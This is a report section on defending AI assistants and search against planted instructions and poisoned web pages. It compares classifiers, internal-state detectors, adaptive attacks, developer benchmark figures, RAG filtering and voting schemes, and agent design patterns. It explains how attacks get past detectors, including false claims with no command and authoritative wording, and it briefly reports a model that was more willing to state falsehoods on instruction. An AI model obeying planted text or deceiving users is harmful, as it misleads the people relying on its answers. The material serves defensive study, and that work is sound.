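### Text classifiers and false alarms

A text classifier is usually a small model that processes outside text before the main model does. It gives each text a score, and the software blocks or removes any text that scores above a threshold. The operator can add a classifier without retraining the main model, even if that model is closed.

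Classifiers learn from known attacks, so new wording can get past them, as it got past Prompt Guard in the shopping study by Yin and colleagues.

False alarms are a problem even for a good classifier, because planted instructions are rare. Let r be the share of pages that contain one, d the share of those pages that the classifier catches, and f the share of clean pages that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged page really contains an instruction is

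dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of planted instructions, wrongly flags 1% of clean pages, and scans 1,240,000 pages. Khodayari and colleagues found a planted instruction on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, about 10 of the scanned pages would contain one. The table compares this rate with two higher ones.

| Pages with an instruction | Instructions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
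|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 | 9.5 | 12,400 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,178 | 12,388 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 11,780 | 12,276 | 49% |

At the rate of planted instructions found on the web, only about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct. For half to be correct, the classifier could flag no more than about one clean page in 130,000.

How much a 1% false-alarm rate matters depends on what the software does after an alarm. If it shows the user a warning, people will soon learn to ignore it. If it silently drops the page, an assistant that reads 20 pages for each question will lose at least one good page in 18% of its answers, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. That may be acceptable when other pages cover the same subject, but not when the user asks about one particular document. Someone could also get a rival's page dropped by posting a suspicious comment on it.

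Classifiers work better where attacks are more common, as they might be among documents sent to an AI reviewer with well-known weaknesses. A court or conference can also have a person check each document the classifier flags.

### Detectors that read a model's internal signals

Other detectors look at the main model's internal state while it processes the text. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five of them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B:

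- PIShield uses the hidden state of the last token in the prompt to judge whether the prompt contains an injection.
- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the outside text.
- The role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues' work, measures how much the outside text resembles a system prompt inside the model.
- The exposure probe looks for signs, just before the answer begins, that the model has encountered an injection.
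- J-Lens translates hidden states into words that the model might be about to use, which can include words about an attack.

For each model, Gupta and Tembey used 2,000 documents with planted instructions and 1,000 harmless ones. They separated the attacks the model obeyed from those it resisted, and scored each detector by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

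| Detector | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
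| J-Lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Overall, the exposure probe was the best detector on Qwen and the worst on Gemma, while PIShield was the best on Gemma and fourth on Qwen. An operator therefore can't pick a detector by its score on a different model.

PIShield and J-Lens did better on the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong internal signal but is also easy for the model to reject. The other three did better on the attacks that worked, perhaps because they measure something closer to the text's influence on the answer. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and co-authors in which a probe detected injections in 634 of a small model's turns. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend itself.

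If the aim is to prevent harm, the attacks that would succeed matter most, which favours Attention Tracker. But the way the researchers built their collection may have helped it. They replaced some failed attacks with versions that succeeded after adding a sentence that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector that reacted to the extra sentence would seem to be detecting success. This can't explain the whole pattern, because only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen were of this kind, and Attention Tracker did even better there.

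The study covered two fairly small models and one prompt format, which labelled the outside text more clearly than many real systems do. Its attackers did not try to evade the detectors. The researchers did not set a detection threshold, so their AUROC results don't give a false-alarm rate. Reading internal signals requires white-box access, so a company that builds on someone else's closed model can't use these detectors.

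Gupta and Tembey also cite evidence that some detectors rely on superficial cues. Features such as the text's length and position could explain one probe's high score, and other probes did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. In another benchmark, AgentDyn, defences that had looked effective in fixed tests blocked helpful instructions from outside sources, such as steps the user would have wanted the agent to follow.

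### Adaptive attacks

In October 2025 Nasr and co-authors reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Researchers have since used adaptive attacks more regularly in their tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) revises its deceptive pop-ups separately for each defence, using the defence's explanations as feedback where available. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes similar tests for programs that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker in these tests knows the programs' rules.

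Developers also train models against automated attackers, which is called adversarial training. OpenAI's GPT-Red system searches for injections that work, and the company trains its models to resist them. Because the attacker keeps changing its methods, the models encounter a wider range of attacks than a fixed set of examples could provide.

Leading models have become much harder to attack as a result of this and other work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind say that by mid-2025 models could resist most of the fixed attacks used in early tests. By autumn 2026 even human attackers were finding few attacks that worked, especially against Gemini. But the researchers found that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably get models to follow instructions in tool output, including models that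 had seemed robust in public tests.

One test used harmless actions as the attacker's goals. A model may refuse a planted order to steal a password because it recognises theft, without considering who gave the order. With a harmless goal, the model can resist only by recognising that the instruction has no authority. An order to praise a camera is also harmless, so this kind of test better indicates whether planted text can steer an answer.

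### Developers' figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about one attempt in 480. The tests came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used in training, so the figure may overstate how well the model resists other methods of attack. Astra also scored 99.99% on instruction hierarchy, but that test covered users trying to override the system or developer, not instructions planted in web pages.

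Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, also dates from September. It describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's own tests cover coding, computer use and browser use. The card also says that the model was more willing than recent Claude models to say something it knew was false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low, so a model that resists injection can still give untruthful answers. Both companies have since released newer versions of these models.

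Attack success rates can differ greatly between settings, so a single figure can be misleading. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack on a coding agent never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

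If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have given an 86% chance of at least one success. The success rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, which suggests that some tasks were easy to attack and others very hard, so persistence helps an attacker less than the usual calculation implies.

The security company PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have achieved any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data, deploy ransomware or tamper with a system. It does not test whether an attacker can bias the agent's recommendation about the bonds.

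The developers' tests also mostly check whether an agent takes an action the user did not want. Such actions are easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent sent a file, while judging whether a summary is slanted requires knowing what a fair one would include. A model that scores 99.79% may still be much easier to steer towards a particular camera, but the published figures don't show whether it is.

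### False claims contain no command

All of these defences target commands, so false claims can get past them. Suppose an attacker plants a page stating only that the camera's battery lasts 14 hours, when it lasts one. Spotlighting marks the sentence as data, which is how the attacker wants the model to treat it. The instruction hierarchy lets outside text inform an answer, so a model that follows it perfectly can still repeat the claim.

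Training with pairs of answers has the same gap. If the user asks for a summary of the page, the resistant answer includes the 14 hours, because that figure is on the page. A text classifier finds no command in the sentence, and Attention Tracker has no competing instruction to detect. The screening model in Zhang and colleagues' test also missed most of CorruptRAG's false passages. Better training against commands would not close that gap, because the model needs evidence about the battery from another source.

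## Safeguards in retrieval, system design and platform rules

An operator can also limit the effect of planted text without relying on the answering model to recognise it. Software can remove pages before the model reads them, compare pages with each other, or restrict what the system does afterwards. Search companies can penalise sites that publish planted text.

### Removing pages before the model reads them

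Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, described a filter that sits between the search engine and the model. It targets pages that contain a planted instruction and use spam techniques to rank well. The filter measures three things about each search result:

- r, its relevance to the question
- a, signs of search spam, such as repeated words or copied text
- i, how much its wording resembles an instruction

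It combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here σ is the same function as in SecAlign's loss, and training determines b and the five weights. The products ar and ir let the same sign of spam count differently on a highly relevant page. The software goes through the top 100 results in order, skips any page that scores above 0.974, and stops when it has kept ten.

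The researchers tested the filter on 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries, using four kinds of planted page. The table shows how often the planted page got into the top ten with keyword retrieval (BM25).

| Planted page | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Main words of the query repeated in the title and opening | 100% | 8.3% |
| Summary written for the query, followed by an instruction | 100% | 23.0% |
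| Copy of a relevant abstract with an instruction added | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Words of the query placed in hidden metadata | 100% | 12.3% |
| Average | 94.1% | 15.8% |

Results were similar with two other retrievers, and the quality of ordinary searches hardly changed. The filter wrongly removed about 0.6% of clean results, slightly above the 0.5% target.

The test covered only the four kinds of page the filter had trained on, and no attacker adapted to the filter. Instructions phrased like ordinary questions got through much more often, in one category half the time. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the filter kept the planted page out of the context in 83. But the two small models in that test had not clearly followed any of the instructions even without the filter, so the test can't show that the filter prevents successful attacks. A false page with no instruction would also lack one of the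 main signs the filter uses.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a filter for false pages like those in PoisonedRAG, which pack the question and the false answer into a short text. Their method, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved text alone. It then counts how often words from the question and that answer, or words with similar meanings, occur in the text:

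density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the text

FilterRAG discards texts with a density of 0.2 or more. Suppose matching words occur 24 times in each of two texts. The filter discards the one with 80 different words, because its density is 0.30, and keeps the one with 200, because its density is 0.12.

On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, FilterRAG cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 3%. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% without planted texts. The test was fairly easy for the filter, because the system retrieved two planted and two clean texts and needed only two for its answer. On another set of questions, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84% to 62% because the filter discarded more clean texts.

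Density measures how a text is written, not whether it is true, so a short, honest answer can look suspicious. An attacker could also lower the density by adding unrelated words, though the page might then lose its rank. Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, so their results don't show whether it would stop other kinds of false page.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on the model's internal state just before it answers. The classifier caught about 98% of poisoned answers, with about 1% false alarms. The models tested were small and are now old, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

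### Answering from each page separately

Another approach limits how much any single page can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each retrieved page alone and then combines the answers. A planted page can spoil the answer drawn from it but not those drawn from other pages. This should also weaken CorruptRAG, whose planted text calls the other pages outdated, because that text is absent when the model answers from those pages.

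If there are only a few possible answers, the system can choose the most common one. Let v₁ be the number of honest pages that support the leading answer, v₂ the number that support the runner-up, and m the number of planted pages. The attacker does best by having every planted page support the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

v₁ − v₂ > m

Suppose the system retrieves ten pages for a question about the battery of the Velo 3, the invented camera. Seven give the correct figure of one hour, and the three lowest-ranked don't mention the battery. Each planted page gives a figure of 14 hours and pushes the lowest-ranked genuine page out of the ten. The last two rows show the result if three of those seven pages have instead copied the false figure.

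| Planted pages | Honest pages with "one hour" | Honest pages with "14 hours" | Total for "14 hours" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | Correct answer guaranteed |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | Correct answer guaranteed |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Tie |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Tie |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | False answer wins |

The attacker needs half of the ten places to force a tie, unless other sites copy the planted page. If they do, one planted page is enough, because the method counts every page, whether or not it got its information independently. Several blogs repeated Germain's hot-dog ranking, for example, and the Pravda network republishes the same material on about 150 sites. In a data void, the planted page may be the only one that answers the question.

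Most answers are free text, and a simple count would treat "one hour" and "It lasts one hour" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the remaining keywords, without access to the pages. In the main short-answer tests with ten answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two. One planted page could not get "14 hours" past that threshold, but two could. The model would then receive both figures, but not the number of pages supporting each.

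Xiang and colleagues calculated how often the final answer would be correct whatever an attacker wrote on one page out of ten. For Mistral-7B on a set of short-answer questions called RealtimeQA, the guaranteed figure was 38%. Accuracy was 72% under the two attacks they tried and 71% with no attack. The guaranteed figure is much lower because it has to cover every possible attack. The method took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also lost detail in longer answers, and Xiang and colleagues did not test questions that require combining facts from several pages.

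*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the detail and also uses the search ranking. It gets a separate answer from each page, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the model those pages in full. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. Ten pages can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, so the system can check them all.

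With a perfect contradiction checker, this method finds exactly the honest pages as long as they outnumber the planted ones. Shen and colleagues also proved that, with an imperfect checker, the chance that a planted page gets into the chosen group approaches zero as the number of pages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough.

The table compares the methods on writing biographies with GPT-4o-mini. The attack was an instruction planted in the last of ten pages, and another model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

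| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.0 |

For larger collections, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly samples a few pages, favouring higher-ranked ones. In tests with 50 pages, it drew two pages at a time, 20 times, and each page was 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it. The top page has about a 99% chance of being drawn at least once, and the last page about 2%. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% when the planted page ranked fiftieth but 54% when it ranked first.

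This defence therefore depends heavily on the search engine. It also depends on planted pages contradicting honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that planted pages must do so because the attacker wants a different answer. That is reasonable for a question about battery life, but a review that just leaves out the battery contradicts nothing. Honest pages may also contradict each other when someone asks which camera to buy.

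### Separating the plan from untrusted text

An assistant that can send emails or make purchases also needs protection against unwanted actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that protect against such actions by restricting what an agent can do. They follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

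CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors introduced in 2025, is one such system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as isolating untrusted content from the component that plans the agent's use of tools. In this kind of design, a model turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. The program can call tools, and it can pass outside text to a second model that has no access to tools. If the user wants to email a friend a summary of a camera review, the program might be:

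```
page = fetch(review)
summary = model("Summarise this review", page)
send_email(friend, summary)
```

An instruction hidden in the review can't add a step or send the email to someone else, because the program fixes the steps and the recipient. But the second model still writes the summary from the review, so the instruction might make it praise the camera. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't redirect the email but can change its contents.

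Like Saxton's program for blocking actions, this design protects what the assistant does but not what it tells the user.

Even a formal proof of security may not cover this problem. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposes comparing an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. This is a sensible test for planted commands, but the imaginary agent could also repeat a false claim about battery life, and the comparison would then show no problem.

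Restricting the form of the second model's output also gives answers some protection. In another of the six designs, a separate model processes each document and may return only a simple value, such as a number or a yes or no. A shopping assistant could use this design to get the battery life from ten reviews, and ordinary software could take the median. A planted review could then supply a false number but not a sales pitch, and a single false number would have little effect on the median. The design is less suited to questions such as whether a camera is pleasant to use, because the user needs more than a number.

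### Whether citations help users

Many assistants link to their sources so that users can check the answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults rated AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants got answers with references, which were either valid or broken, invented or otherwise wrong. References made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and invalid references had the same effect as valid ones.

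The experiment measured trust and did not test whether people could spot planted claims. Other research suggests that many would not check the sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites studies in which people often did not open the links. Checking sources helped people judge when to rely on an answer, but some still relied on answers too much. People paid more attention to evidence shown within the answer, for example under a drop-down button, than to a link to another site.

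Opening the link may not expose a planted page, because the page, unlike an invented reference, exists and supports the claim. The user also has to judge who wrote it and why, and a familiar web address is a poor guide. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examined ten AI search platforms and found that they repeatedly cited the same domains, many of which let people with ordinary accounts publish. The researchers' own test posts appeared in both the citations and the answers. They also paid one GEO company for its service, and the result suggested that such placement can be bought, though a single purchase can't show how common this is.

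The list of citations may also omit the page responsible for a manipulated answer. In Nestaas and colleagues' test of Bing, when the attack worked, Bing usually didn't mention the page with the hidden instructions. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* recommends that defenders check where a cited page came from, how it was published and how quickly it became a source. A platform can do this more easily than a user with one link.

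### Google's spam rules

Search companies can also act against the publisher. In a May 2026 clarification, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam, Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

Google may lower an offending site's rank or remove it from the results, automatically or after human review. A site that keeps trying to get around the rules may also lose access to features such as Top Stories and have more of its sections removed from the results. These penalties affect the site, which may not belong to the person who benefits, so a seller who posts fake praise on someone else's forum risks little if Google penalises the forum.

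Some of the rules ban methods that are fairly easy to define, such as inserting text only when a search engine requests the page. Other rules, such as the ban on producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, depend on the publisher's purpose. Lists in which a company ranks itself first are a difficult case. PPC Land reports that search specialists found in May 2025 that such lists were enough to get a company's claim into AI Overviews.

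Praise on other people's sites is even harder to judge. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google's guide to AI search advises site owners not to seek "inauthentic mentions", but this is optimisation advice, not a spam rule. PPC Land points out that Google has not explained how its systems will distinguish manufactured mentions from genuine ones. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of stopping manipulation at its source.

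Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google had released four spam updates in 2026 by early October. Google did not disclose what the March update targeted. In *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, Montti (2026) linked a summer update to mass-produced AI text. Such an update might not catch one carefully written false review.

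Ray, the search specialist who had advised Germain, looked at 100 searches for business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited a page on which a company had ranked itself first, 83% didn't recommend that company. This suggests that the tactic often fails, at least in this market. It doesn't show that Google's rules are the reason, because there is no comparison with how often the same companies would be recommended without such pages. Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject, since she works with companies that Google has penalised.

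Google gave further warnings in October. Its search representative John Mueller advised against low-effort tactics such as these lists, saying that Google's systems would eventually catch them (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Google also extended its guidance on spam posted by users to tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). This matters for AI answers because the sites they cite often accept posts from anyone.

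Competition law may limit what Google can do about promotional pages on trusted sites. Google's site reputation policy covers outside material that a site publishes mainly because the site already ranks well. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into that policy under the Digital Markets Act, PPC Land reports. Google may penalise the pages directly outside the European Economic Area, but within it Google may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site, and the owner can take a dispute to mediation. A camera advertisement on a newspaper's website could therefore disappear from search results in New York but still appear in Paris, ranked without the benefit of the newspaper's reputation.
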